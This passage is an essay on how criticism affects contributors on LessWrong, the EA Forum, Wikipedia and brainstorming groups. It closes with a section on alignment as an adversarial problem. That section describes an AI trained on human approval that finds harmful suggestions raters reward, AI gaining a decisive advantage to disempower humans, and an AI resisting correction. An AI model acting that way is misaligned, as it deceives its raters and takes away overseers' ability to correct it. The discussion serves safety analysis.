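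Davis and Achmiz thought there were milder remedies. Authors could already block Achmiz from commenting on their posts, and eight had done so. Davis thinks this should have been enough. Habryka disagrees because Achmiz had attacked authors for using the block. In July 2025, after one author blocked Achmiz, he and others called that author a coward elsewhere on the site. Achmiz denies ever calling for anyone to punish such authors, and Davis found only comments that a reasonable person might want to make.

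### The authors who were said to have left

In a footnote, Habryka wrote that many "top authors" had named Achmiz as a top reason they didn't want to post or comment on LessWrong. In June 2025 he had told Achmiz that this was true of more than half the authors who had over ten posts that Achmiz had commented on. He listed Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander, Jacob Falkovich, Elizabeth van Nostrand and himself, and said there were dozens of others.

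Davis asked some of these people and looked up what others had written. Yudkowsky didn't reply. The table lists the other statements that either side relied on, along with Hoffman's own.

| Author | What they said about Achmiz |
|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | Has no direct opinion of him and can't remember any personal experience with him |
| Jacob Falkovich | Found him disagreeable, then learned it was deliberate and came to see it positively (2018) |
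| Benjamin Hoffman | Finds him annoying, but denies that their quarrel was a major reason for leaving |
| Duncan Sabien | Kept an essay off LessWrong because of him |
| Elizabeth van Nostrand | Thought it would be good if he left |
| DirectedEvolution | Counted him among three people who made the site worse for them, but opposed sitewide bans for causing discomfort (2023) |
| Lukas Gloor | Found his questions very off-putting (2023), but had liked a couple of his comments a year later |
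| Trinley Goldenberg | Felt sneered at, and thanked the moderators for the ban |

Sabien is the only clear case of an author withholding work because of Achmiz. He told Achmiz, "It's not on LessWrong because of you, specifically". Several of the others disliked Achmiz's comments but didn't say they had posted less. Habryka says he and Alexander talked about Achmiz around 2019. Alexander doesn't remember this but trusts Habryka's memory.

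In his exchange with Achmiz, Habryka quoted a tally that Arnold had made from memory two years earlier. Arnold counted seven well-established users, not including moderators, who had complained about Achmiz. One said they had left because of him, and three or four others said he was typical of a problem that made them take part less. If the tally is accurate, the site lost some contributions because of him, but nobody outside the moderation team can check it.

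The two men also disagreed about what a top author is. Habryka meant roughly the 50 or 100 active authors who, in his judgement, contribute most to the site. He counted Gloor, who had written five posts, but not Gordon Worley, who had more than twice as much karma. Achmiz said that most readers would expect the term to mean something they could look up, and that by Habryka's definition only Habryka could say who the top authors were.

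Achmiz had claimed that no example had ever turned out to be straightforwardly true. Habryka searched old threads for 20 more minutes before finding Sabien's sentence, which was addressed to Achmiz himself. Habryka was annoyed at having to prove something he thought Achmiz already knew. Achmiz answered that if someone shows you a white raven and it turns out to be black, you should doubt their other white ravens. He also said that people with power over a forum should have to prove what they say about its members.

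This exchange illustrates the dispute. A one-sentence denial took up 20 minutes of Habryka's time, as his effort ratio would suggest, but it also led to an uncheckable claim being replaced with one that anyone could check.

Habryka says he would have banned Achmiz even without the complaints, because he had seen the effects himself. Davis replies that if Achmiz threatened the site's survival, we should expect good authors to have complained about him. Finding few such complaints would therefore be evidence against Habryka's account.

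Some people also valued the site less without Achmiz. One commenter said they were leaving in protest at the ban. Another member estimated in July 2025 that LessWrong would be worth about 5% less to them without him. A year later they wrote that its value to them had dropped, but they weren't sure how much of this was due to the ban. A third wanted someone to check their unusual beliefs about language models, but expected downvotes rather than questions. They kept thinking of the ban when they considered posting.

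All of this evidence is either testimony or estimates by moderators who had argued with Achmiz for years. Neither side measured how authors' posting changed after he questioned them and compared it with the posting of similar authors he did not question. Without that comparison, nobody can say how many posts his comments prevented or improved.

### The same complaint on the EA Forum

Sabien had described the general problem in an essay about Socrates. Criticism drives away the most sensitive authors first, which leaves more critics for each author who stays, so the next most sensitive leave too. Suppose critics write 1,000 comments a month and 100 authors each publish one post, so each author gets 10 comments. If a comment takes ten minutes to write and five times as long to answer, each author needs over eight hours to answer them all. If 40 authors leave and the critics write as much as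 before, each remaining author gets about 17 comments and needs almost fourteen hours. The cycle stops if critics write less when there are fewer posts, or if enough new authors arrive.

An anonymous member of the EA Forum for over seven years reposted the essay there, saying they had more or less stopped posting on both sites for the reasons Sabien gives. They guessed that for every well-known author who leaves, tens to more than a hundred others leave without saying anything, but gave no evidence for the number.

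Several readers recognised the problem. One had heard from several leading people in EA that they hated posting on the forum and were scared of the comments. Another wanted authors to be able to switch comments off, and thought comment sections put off readers as well as writers.

Yet the EA Forum is the more polite of the two sites. Habryka mentions it alongside LinkedIn as something LessWrong should not become. An EA Forum reader who found posting stressful said that people there go out of their way to thank authors, even when they are about to criticise them, and that the moderators deal with rudeness better than those on most forums. The same reader gave another reason for not posting, unrelated to comments. Many featured posts are by people with doctorates whom an EA organisation has paid to do the research full-time, and anyone who compares their own spare-time draft with one of these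 posts may decide not to publish it.

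## Forum rules for critical comments

LessWrong's moderators banned Achmiz from the whole site, but they prefer smaller tools where those work. Each one lets an author, a moderator or the voters restrict what people post, so each can also stop a critic who is right. These were the main rules in 2026:

| Tool | Rule |
|---|---|
| Authors' own norms | Authors choose a moderation style before they can moderate comments on their posts |
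| Authors' bans and deletions | Authors need 50 karma to moderate their personal posts, and 2,000 to moderate posts that the site has promoted to its front page |
| Votes | Readers vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it, but posts get only the quality vote |
| Rate limits | LessWrong automatically limits how often heavily downvoted people can contribute |
| New users | Moderators review a person's first contributions |
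| AI-written text | Authors must put it in labelled blocks, and the site rejects posts with too much of it outside them |
| Alignment Forum | Members post directly, and other people submit work for review |

### The case for active moderation

The moderators take their guiding principle from Yudkowsky's 2009 essay "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism". He argued that good online communities often die because their members are too reluctant to remove anyone. A few newcomers make the discussion worse, some of the best members leave, and the discussion gets worse again. Those who could stop this hold back because removing people feels like censorship. Habryka has called the essay necessary for LessWrong to exist.

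Few people in the later disputes wanted an unmoderated site. One of the main objectors said they generally approved of the moderators' work but objected to authors deciding which of their own critics could comment.

### Authors who moderate their critics

An author can choose "easy going", "norm enforcing" or "reign of terror" as a moderation style, and people see the choice when they start typing a comment. "Reign of terror" means the author will delete comments freely. With these powers, an author can end a draining exchange without waiting for a moderator.

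The programmer with ten objections has just joined and can't use the moderation tools until she earns 50 karma. Established authors can use them, although they may already hear too little criticism.

Habryka announced the tools in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018). One commenter noticed that the karma thresholds would let Yudkowsky delete comments on his promoted posts but exclude most other authors. Yudkowsky had made this power a condition of taking part. Habryka agreed that this was a big consideration, but said he had already wanted authors to moderate their own posts when he first discussed the new site with Yudkowsky. In 2025 Yudkowsky said the tools hadn't brought him back to LessWrong. He hadn't used them on comments he considered elaborate misinterpretations, because he didn't think the audience would sympathise.

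A commenter on the announcement objected that authors would have to judge their critics when they were most likely to be biased, and would be tempted to silence the most effective ones. Someone answered that a banned critic can still write a separate post, which is more likely to improve the discussion than a reply deep in a thread. The first commenter thought a ban would still discourage other critics and make the remaining criticism harder to find.

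The author who blocked Achmiz in July 2025 did so after Achmiz criticised a post of his that recommended religion. Achmiz's comment was at the top of the comments section, with 39 points for quality and 34 for agreement, so the author had blocked the critic whose objection his readers rated most highly. He may still have been right to block him, because readers don't have to deal with a critic the way an author does, but it is a bad sign for a system that relies on authors to recognise useful criticism.

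A public log records deletions and bans. A commenter proposed it in 2018 because the first version of the tools let authors delete comments without a trace. Moderators also say they would step in if an author abused the power to delete or ban. One moderator said that if an author banned three people after they wrote decisive critiques, the three could publish their criticisms together and might get more karma than the original post. If the author instead banned his only critic, and the critic then left the site, the moderator might take away the author's power to ban and invite the critic back. But moderators can only do this if they notice, and they could easily miss a critic who leaves quietly.

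Authors rarely ban anyone, and one moderator said they would have approved almost every ban so far. The objectors thought this weakened the case for the tool, since it brought LessWrong little benefit and caused a large argument whenever someone used it.

They suggested a mute button that would hide a critic's comments from the author. Everyone else could still read the comments, which would be labeled as hidden from the author. A moderator replied that this works badly in a group, because if other people take up the muted person's point, the author has to follow a conversation with pieces missing. But muting would relieve an author who feels obliged to answer, and readers would still see the criticism. The moderator's objection is stronger when the author wants to shape the whole discussion.

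In 2018, Rob Bensinger proposed that readers email their responses to the author, who would publish the best ones under the post. He thought a comment section could work like a journal, which rejects most submissions without anyone feeling attacked. This might make rejection less hurtful, but the author would still choose which criticism to publish.

### Rules about tone

One participant in the 2025 dispute doubted that a rule that only asks critics to be polite is safer than a ban. They argued that people take offence when something lowers their status, and that strong criticism nearly always does so because it implies that the author wrote something seriously flawed. On this view, an author who removes all offensive comments will also remove most strong criticism.

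Someone else rewrote Achmiz's comment on religion, making it 166 characters shorter. They rated the new version about 4 or 5 out of 10 for rudeness and the original 8. The rewrite still said that joining an organised religion exposes people to intense pressure to believe false things. A defender of the original replied that the meaning had changed. Achmiz had written that people who relax their standards "very quickly" descend into confusion, but the rewrite said only that they can. It also left out his claim that the false beliefs are very harmful.

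The rewrite shows that a critic can be much less rude and keep the main objection. But it also shows how easily a request for a softer tone becomes a request for a weaker claim. A moderator who wants only a softer tone could ask the critic to remove the mockery but keep the estimates of harm and likelihood.

### The archipelago

LessWrong's moderators don't want to impose one standard of politeness on everyone. Some favour an *archipelago* of many small spaces with different norms, where people choose which to join. There, the programmer could post an early draft and ask only for help improving it, then post a later one and ask people to find its flaws. Habryka argues that authors know better than anyone what dealing with a particular critic is like, and that his staff don't have time to maintain the quality of every discussion.

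This works on blogging platforms such as Substack, where each blog is clearly a separate place. One commenter pointed out that LessWrong gives authors a blog owner's powers but puts all their posts together, as a forum does. Older forums had a convention that a moderator who had joined an argument let a colleague moderate it. Under the archipelago model, the moderator is the author, who is usually part of the argument. Another critic complained that LessWrong's redesigned feed doesn't show people whose rules will apply when they reply.

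People can't easily move to another forum if all the readers are on this one. When a moderator told an objector to build another forum, the objector replied that forums benefit too much from being large for that to work. The archipelago model also suits writers better than readers, who may need to search several places to learn what is wrong with a post.

### Votes and rate limits

LessWrong added a separate agreement vote for comments in 2022. With only one vote, a reader who found a comment well argued but wrong had to choose between rewarding the argument and registering disagreement. The separate vote lets readers disagree with unpopular criticism without making it less visible.

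Some users also want agreement votes on posts, which the EA Forum already has. A LessWrong moderator was reluctant because a post usually makes many claims, so a single agreement score would mean little. A user replied that readers already use the quality vote to cheer or boo a whole post. An agreement score might be meaningless but still keep some of those reactions out of the quality score. This seems a good reason to try it, although readers could still use both votes to punish the same opinion.

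Rate limits matter more, because they use votes to restrict how often someone can write. In a comment under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a member of the team proposed limiting users by default to one comment a day and one post a week until they had received some upvotes. The current rule applies to users who have been heavily downvoted.

Limiting how often a critic can comment protects authors from having to answer too many comments. Suppose a critic writes six comments a day and each takes the author 50 minutes to answer. A limit of one comment a day reduces the author's work from five hours to 50 minutes. Unlike a ban, it still lets the critic raise the most important point.

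A comment limit also makes a conversation very slow. During a debate about moderation, one person under a one-comment limit apologised in advance for how long their replies would take. If people downvote what they disagree with, an automatic limit will restrict critics for being unpopular, however good their arguments are.

### New users and AI-written text

LessWrong tightened its screening after an influx of people who were more interested in discussing AI than in the site's standards of argument, according to *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. A moderator now compares a first post to a job application. Screening spares authors some repetitive comments from people who haven't read earlier discussions, but it may also keep out a programmer or someone from another field who has a new objection and doesn't know the local vocabulary.

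AI has made screening harder, because a fluent post no longer shows that anyone has thought about it. The March 2026 rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* let authors use AI for research and light editing, but require them to label text that an AI wrote or substantially revised, even if a person edited it afterwards. A detector checks posts, including those by established users, and the site automatically rejects any that score above a threshold.

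The moderators want readers to be able to trust that a post expresses what its author believes. If someone asks why an author is so confident, the author shouldn't have to admit that an AI supplied the sentence. AI also changes the ratio of the time it takes to answer a criticism to the time it takes to write one. If AI cuts the time to write an objection from ten minutes to one and the author still needs 50 minutes to answer, the ratio rises from 5 to 50.

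But some people with good ideas write better with help. A user who commented on the earlier *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* compared two of their comments in the same thread. The one written with an AI's help had 13 upvotes, while the one written alone had 1. Two comments prove little, but the user's worry was reasonable. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, dictates drafts and has an AI tidy them before he edits the result. He feared he would have to label several popular posts as AI-written, but the moderators told him the posts were fine and none would have triggered the detector. An unknown author with the same habits might not get such a quick answer.

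The EA Forum first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed too much, and others claimed to have substantially edited text that they had hardly touched. In July 2026 the Forum switched to labelling posts automatically with an AI-text detector. Readers can still decide for themselves whether to trust a labelled post, so a mistaken label does less harm than a mistaken rejection would.

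### A comment moved off the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum's membership rule is meant to let researchers discuss their work without facing every passing objection, but it has had mixed results. A LessWrong moderator once cited it as a good example of an archipelago, but by 2025 considered its structure "a pretty big mistake".

An older case shows how hard it is to write a rule even for members. In a thread about a debate between AI researchers, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, someone briefly criticised one side's reasoning. A moderator moved the comment so that it appeared only on LessWrong, and explained why. The moderator thought it could be valid to object that people were using the wrong style of reasoning for the problem, but explaining this to someone who reasons that way takes a long argument. It is much easier to write that you aren't convinced and briefly point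 to the reason. A comment that points to a foundational obstacle can therefore look a lot like low-effort criticism.

The moderator added that, to researchers with other agendas, many research agendas seem to have foundational obstacles. One example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI tries to learn what a person wants while helping them get it. Someone who thinks CIRL can't produce an AI that accepts correction has an important objection, but it applies to every post about CIRL. The moderator suggested discussing it in depth in one place instead of raising it under each post.

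Suppose six agendas each produce ten posts a year, and supporters of each of the other five leave their main objection under every post. That makes 300 comments but only 30 different objections. It would be far more useful to have one careful discussion of each objection.

The objection that would save researchers the most wasted work may be a single sentence they have heard many times, which makes it hard for any rule to handle. A minimum length would remove it but let through a long, trivial complaint. A rule against repetition would remove it even if nobody had ever answered it. Requiring politeness doesn't help either, since a foundational objection takes just as long to answer when it is polite. A moderator has to know the subject to tell whether the sentence stands for a good argument, and a moderator who knows the subject probably favours a particular research agenda.

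Moving the comment was fairly mild. It stayed public, and its author, who hadn't meant to post it on the Alignment Forum, agreed with the principle. Another reader also accepted the decision, despite "screaming internally" at the reasoning in the debate. But the proposed discussion of obstacles only helps if someone writes it and authors link to it. Otherwise, moving short objections elsewhere lets researchers continue a programme without addressing its most serious problem.

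### Critics of high estimates of AI risk

Moderators' own views matter most on whether AI is likely to cause catastrophe, the question that brought many people to LessWrong. One user said that more than one excellent critic of pessimism about AI had cut back on posting because it was gruelling and unrewarding. The user thought readers held arguments that catastrophe is unlikely to a higher standard and tolerated more rudeness from prominent pessimists. Each critic who leaves makes the remaining audience more pessimistic, which makes posting harder for the next critic.

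A moderator agreed that the site would tend to drift this way and probably needed to do more about it. The team already gives some preference to new authors and ideas when it chooses posts to feature. The moderator also asked for the critics' names in private, to find out why they had cut back. Another said they try to moderate criticism of AI risk more leniently, but can't easily tell whether they are undercorrecting or overcorrecting for their own bias. The user who had complained accepted that the team tries hard, and attributed the problem mainly to the audience.

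Critics don't always do badly in the votes. In another thread, one participant complained that readers kept upvoting posts by Matthew Barnett, who had argued with Yudkowsky, even though Barnett misread the people he criticised. Another participant thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood Barnett at least as much. If moderators or authors could delete whatever they considered a misreading, the survival of Barnett's criticism would depend on which participant they agreed with.

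Neither side gave figures. The moderators could check part of the complaint by sampling rejected posts and rate-limited users, along with accepted ones. Outsiders with different views on AI risk would then rate the quality of the writing without seeing the votes or decisions. If sceptics needed higher ratings to get the same treatment, the complaint about the site's rules would be correct. Finding out whether sceptics stopped posting because of the comments would require asking the people who left.

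## What experiments show about criticism and output

The evidence from people who stopped posting on LessWrong is mostly anecdotal. Researchers in other fields have measured how criticism affects output by changing the rules for brainstorming groups and by tracking online contributors after someone rejected their work. None of the studies below involved alignment researchers, so the results apply to alignment research only as far as its conditions match those in the studies.

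### Osborn's rule and the cost of waiting

Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, popularised brainstorming in the mid-20th century. He told groups to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on one another's suggestions, and criticise nothing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improve Creative Brainstorming With Constructive Criticism* quotes his view that creativity is "so delicate a flower" that discouragement often kills it early. He also claimed that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

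In 1958 three psychologists tested the second claim by having people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They then pooled the lists of four people who had worked alone, counting repeated ideas once. The pooled lists contained nearly twice as many ideas as the real groups' lists. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. People working alone did better in 18 of them, and there was no difference in the other four, which all used groups of two.

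Groups therefore lose ideas even when they follow Osborn's rule. People may still fear silent judgment, leave the work to the rest of the group, or lose ideas while waiting to speak. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to separate these explanations. The first suggested that leaving the work to others was a minor cause.

To test fear of judgement, researchers had 36 students brainstorm alone. Some only spoke their ideas into a microphone. Others were also told that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating them, or that psychology classes would watch them on video. Students with no audience averaged about 47 ideas per topic, and students in each of the other groups averaged about 26. Expecting to be judged cut output by 45%, even though nobody criticised the students' ideas.

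This result calls for some caution because an earlier experiment with a similar mirror and judges found no effect. Diehl and Stroebe also didn't rate the quality of these ideas, and the missing ones may have been the worst. In their first experiment, groups with more ideas also had more good ones (a correlation of 0.82), but that experiment didn't include the threat of judges.

Waiting mattered more. In the last experiment, 60 students worked in groups of four on how to reduce unemployment. Some of them sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member was speaking.

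| Condition | Average number of ideas from four people |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, able to hear the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, unable to hear the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms with lights, free to speak at any time | 103 |
| Working individually without lights | 106 |

The first three conditions didn't differ significantly, although in one of them nobody could hear the others' ideas, let alone judge them. Each condition had only three sets of four people, but the gap between waiting and not waiting is very large. A later review, *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), also identifies taking turns as the major cause of the loss. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx suggested that the delay between having an idea and saying it makes it harder to think of more.

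People on a forum don't have to wait for others to finish typing, so they avoid the largest drawback of brainstorming in a group. An author drafting a post is more like the students who worked alone and expected an audience. The remaining experiment suggests that it matters whether the audience judges her individually. When students working alone expected individual assessment, the threat of judges reduced the combined output of four students from 102 ideas to 66. When they expected the researchers to assess only their pooled ideas, it fell only from 82 to 78. A forum post shows its author's username, so she can't share the blame with a group.

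Diehl and Stroebe also describe an older study relevant to newcomers. Groups produced the fewest ideas when every member believed that all the others had been in such groups before, and these members reported feeling more inhibited. But they may also have contributed less because they thought the experienced members would manage without them.

### Instructions to criticise

These experiments varied whether people expected to be judged. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues varied the rule about criticism itself in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004). They asked 52 groups in Berkeley and 39 in Paris to spend 20 minutes thinking of ways to reduce traffic congestion. In each group, four people talked and a fifth wrote down the ideas.

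Groups given only the task came up with 17.9 ideas on average. Groups encouraged to say anything that came to mind, but told not to criticise, averaged 21.2. Those given the same encouragement but told to debate and even criticise each other's ideas averaged 23.1.

The debating groups produced 29% more ideas than groups with no extra instructions, which suggests that criticism doesn't mainly silence people and is good evidence against a general ban on it. The evidence that criticism beats Osborn's rule is much weaker, because the debating groups produced only 9% more ideas than the no-criticism groups, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference became statistically significant only when Nemeth and colleagues combined the two countries and added ideas that people wrote down after the discussion.

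Even that test probably overstates the evidence, because it treated each person as an independent case. The four members of a group weren't independent, since each member's score included a quarter of the group's ideas, and that share made up over three-quarters of the average score. The researchers also counted the ideas without rating their quality.

Nemeth and colleagues offer several explanations. Permission to criticise may make an objection feel less personal, or people may find it liberating to break a rule of politeness. They favour the explanation that hearing competing views makes people think more widely. In their other experiments, sincere disagreement stimulated more creative solutions than a devil's advocate did. If this carries over to ARC's game, a builder should learn more from a breaker who really doubts the proposal than from one who is only playing the role.

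In *Cooperative Criticism*, Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta (2021) held 100 sessions in which stakeholders brainstormed about MIT's controversial expansion into Kendall Square, a nearby part of Cambridge, Massachusetts. They told about half of the groups to be careful not to criticise anyone's ideas, and the rest to feel free to do so.

The researchers also varied the task. Groups in the cooperative setting only had to come up with ideas. In the competitive setting they also had to pick out one idea as the most promising, which set members' suggestions against each other. Walsh, in *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?*, reports how groups that could criticise compared with groups that had to avoid it:

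| Setting | Number of ideas | Creativity, as outside observers rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 16% higher | 17% higher |
| Competitive | 16% lower | 23% lower |

People in the cooperative groups may have criticised each other more constructively. To check this, Curhan and colleagues gave every participant the same criticism in a laboratory negotiation between a union and a company's management. The criticism helped when two union members were looking for solutions together but did harm when one person represented the union and the other management, so its effect depended on whether people thought they were on the same side.

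Whether people are competing may reconcile Nemeth's and Osborn's views. Nemeth's groups had nothing to compete over, so members could treat an objection as help. Osborn's fear of criticism makes more sense where people have their own ideas to defend and an objection helps a rival. *Negotiation research you can use*, from the Program on Negotiation, advises forbidding criticism while opposing parties are generating ideas and encouraging it in a group with a common goal.

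Diehl and Stroebe's result fits less well, because their students produced fewer ideas without hearing any criticism. The students expected outsiders to judge them, which may feel more like a contest than a collaboration, but nobody tested that. Surprisingly, just asking a group to choose its best idea was enough to reverse the effect, so other small details of the setting might matter too.

### Reverts on Wikipedia

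Wikipedia's records can show whether criticism makes people leave for good, which a session of 15 or 20 minutes is too short to show. Any editor may *revert*, or undo, someone else's change, and the site keeps a history of what both editors do next.

Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011), in *Don't Bite the Newbies*, collected 200,000 reverted Wikipedia edits and 200,000 that were not reverted, each by a different person. They excluded reverts of vandalism. They compared each editor's work in the week before with their work in the four weeks after, and checked who was still editing after eight weeks.

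The regression implies that a revert roughly halved an editor's odds of still editing by then (e<sup>−0.681</sup> ≈ 0.51). Those who stayed edited less for a while, but the chance that one of their edits would be reverted fell by about 4 percentage points, from a base of about 11%.

Halfaker and colleagues combined these effects by multiplying the words an editor added each day by the number of later revisions in which those words survived. On this measure, the gain in quality outweighed the lost work, even counting editors who had left. This is some of the best evidence that a community can reject a lot of work, lose some contributors, and still benefit overall.

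But the editors may partly have learned to be more cautious. After a revert, the number of words they changed per edit fell by 75–100 relative to other editors, and they removed less of the text that had survived earlier revisions. Careful small edits are good for an encyclopedia, but if research were measured by how much of it other people leave alone, a retreat to easy problems could look like an improvement.

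Newcomers were more likely than experienced editors to leave after a revert, but those who stayed improved the most. Editors with over a year's experience were back to normal within two weeks, while those with less than a month's took more than four weeks. Reverts by experienced editors drove away more people than reverts by beginners, but the people who stayed improved no more than those reverted by beginners. Experienced editors may be better at recognizing people who are unlikely to improve, or they may have forgotten what it is like to be new.

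The 2011 study did not establish whether reverts were driving away good newcomers or mostly people Wikipedia could do without. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues examined this question in 2013 in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*. Five raters judged samples of about 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 by their first editing session, without seeing the date. The researchers called newcomers "desirable" if they were at least trying to contribute.

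Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. The overall quality of newcomers stayed about the same, so an influx of vandals doesn't explain the fall.

First-session reverts can't explain all of the decline either. Even if every reverted newcomer in the 2006 sample stayed, at least (25.6 − 6.1)/93.9 ≈ 21% of the others must have stayed. In the 2007 sample, at most 11.7/81.8 ≈ 14% of newcomers without a first-session revert could have stayed. So something else was also putting people off, whether later reverts, deleted articles, more complicated rules or a cause outside Wikipedia. Each sample contained only about 80 desirable newcomers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the regression also found a decline over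 the years that rejection didn't account for.

How editors rejected a change also seems to have mattered. Experienced Wikipedia editors had begun using programs that let them reject changes very quickly, and by 2010 these tools accounted for 40% of reverts of desirable newcomers' work. Newcomers were even less likely to stay after this kind of revert, although the estimate is imprecise.

The program Huggle lets people approve or reject an edit with a single click. When a newcomer tried to discuss a revert, experienced editors who had used Huggle replied only 7% of the time. Those who had reverted by hand still replied 56% of the time in 2010, after their response rate had fallen. Huggle made it much quicker to reject an edit but no quicker to learn what was wrong with it, which is the imbalance Habryka's effort ratio describes.

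Contact with another person may help newcomers stay. Desirable newcomers who received a message from another editor had about twice the odds of staying, though people who stay longer also have more time to receive one. In *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?*, Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues (2012) experimented with the standard warnings to newcomers and found that different wordings worked best for people with different reasons for joining. The 2011 paper also cites a study in which constructive criticism led newcomers to contribute relatively more afterwards, while praise didn't.

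### Quality gained and contributors lost

Suppose a share *s* of newcomers stay and each produces work worth *q* on average. The total value is proportional to *sq*. If criticism cuts *s* from 25% to 15%, *q* has to rise by two-thirds to keep the total the same. Someone who looks only at the people who stayed will see better work and may conclude that the criticism was worthwhile, even if *q* rose by only a third and the total fell by a fifth.

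This calculation suits an encyclopedia, whose value comes from adding up many contributions, but it suits research less well if a few exceptional ideas provide most of the value. In that case, the loss depends heavily on whether the people who left would have had those ideas, which neither *s* nor the average *q* measures.

### Downvotes on news sites

Unlike a revert, a downvote leaves a person's work in place. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four news sites: CNN, Breitbart, a gaming site and a Korean entertainment site.

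People who write bad comments get more downvotes, so simply comparing popular and unpopular commenters would be misleading. The researchers trained a model to predict readers' votes from a comment's words alone. They then paired people with similar histories whose comments the model rated equally good, but where readers had liked one comment and disliked the other. Finally, they compared each person's next three comments.

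People whose comments were badly received went on to write more comments and worse ones, and they became more likely to downvote others. A good reception made little difference to how much or how well people wrote. People who received no feedback were the most likely to leave.

The matching is fairly rough because the model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with the actual votes. Two comments that it rated as equal could differ a lot, and the disliked one may have been worse. The comparison also covers only comments with at least ten votes, about a tenth of the total.

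Reverted Wikipedia editors contributed less but improved, while downvoted commenters contributed more and got worse. One possible reason is that Wikipedia editors have to satisfy someone else before their words can stay in an article. A commenter's words stay up whatever readers think, and nobody has to tell the commenter what was wrong. This is a guess, because neither study compared reverts and downvotes on the same site.

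### How far the results apply to alignment forums

LessWrong's votes are anonymous and come mostly from strangers, as in the communities that Cheng and colleagues studied. If its users respond in the same way, downvoting a bad critic may lead to more bad criticism, which would make the site's limits on heavily downvoted users look sensible. Newcomers whose posts get no response may also be more likely to leave than those who get a mixed one. This would fit Shimi's view that alignment researchers often suffer from too little feedback.

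A vote gives no reasons, and a Wikipedia revert may come with only a stock warning. A critique on LessWrong can run to several pages, and the author can answer it, ask what it means or persuade the critic to withdraw it. People should learn more from this than from a downvote, though answering it also takes them longer. Many LessWrong authors are experts. If they resemble Wikipedia's veterans, criticism will discourage them only briefly but won't improve their work much either, and its strongest effects, good and bad, will be on newcomers.

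The brainstorming experiments are most relevant to what happens before anyone posts. While the programmer is still listing possible plans, the thought of ten critics may stop her from writing some of them down. Once she has spent three months on one plan, she needs to know whether it works, and counting ideas in a 15-minute session doesn't show her how to find out. In an established method called the Nominal Group Technique, people first think of ideas alone, then meet to evaluate them. She could similarly list her plans in private and ask for criticism once she has chosen one.

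It is harder to say whether a forum resembles Curhan's cooperative setting or his competitive one. Alignment researchers all want a method that works, but they also compete for readers, jobs and grants. The laboratory result suggests that the programmer would benefit more from her ten objections if she thought the commenters wanted her plan to succeed than if she saw them as rivals, even if the wording were the same.

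## Why an adversarial problem needs harsh critics

The programmer may learn more from critics she believes are on her side, but some researchers worry far more about whether anyone finds the flaw in her plan than about how she feels. They compare alignment with computer security, where a system has to withstand people who are trying to break it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A capable AI under pressure to score well may find any gap in its safeguards.
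2. People may be unable to recover from some of the resulting failures.
3. Designers are bad judges of their own designs.
4. Somebody else must therefore attack each design before anyone relies on it.

### How optimisation finds gaps

Yudkowsky set out much of this case in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between Coral, a computer security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist who doubts that security needs special methods. Coral asks Amber to imagine a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program misbehave, and it receives a billion random inputs a second. The average wait for a bad one is

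10²⁴⁰⁰ / (10¹⁰⁰ × 10⁹) = 10²²⁹¹ seconds

The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old, so random testing would never reveal the problem. An attacker who understands the program might still find a bad input. Coral adds that, even without malice, any process that selects strongly for one outcome can push a system into states its designer never imagined.

The programmer wants to reward an AI when people like its suggestions. Suppose that one possible suggestion in a million is harmful but looks better to her raters than any honest one. An AI that picked suggestions at random would almost never offer it. But if the AI searches through ten million suggestions and offers the one that raters would like best, the chance that its search includes a harmful one is

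1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)<sup>10,000,000</sup> ≈ 99.995%

and it will then offer that one. The AI doesn't need to wish anyone harm.

"Any gap" is too strong, though, because a search for high ratings favours only the gaps that raise ratings, and only if the AI is capable enough to find them. The programmer's critics should therefore look for harmful suggestions that raters would reward. Other flaws may matter too, but this argument gives no special reason to expect the AI to exploit them.

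People also sometimes cope with attackers they never planned for. PayPal's founders didn't expect fraud to be a problem, yet the company owed much of its success to becoming good at fighting it. PayPal could learn from each fraud because no single one put it out of business.

### Failures that nobody can repair

Alignment researchers might not be able to learn that way if Yudkowsky is right that they get no second chance after the first critical try. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) links the first critical try to the point, if there is one, when AI systems gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try.

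Yudkowsky (2026) uses space probes to illustrate the problem in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Engineers knew they couldn't repair the Viking 1 lander in person once it was on Mars, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The engineers never regained contact, so they couldn't send a fix. A method for correcting a misbehaving AI could fail in the same way if the AI's misbehaviour includes resisting correction.

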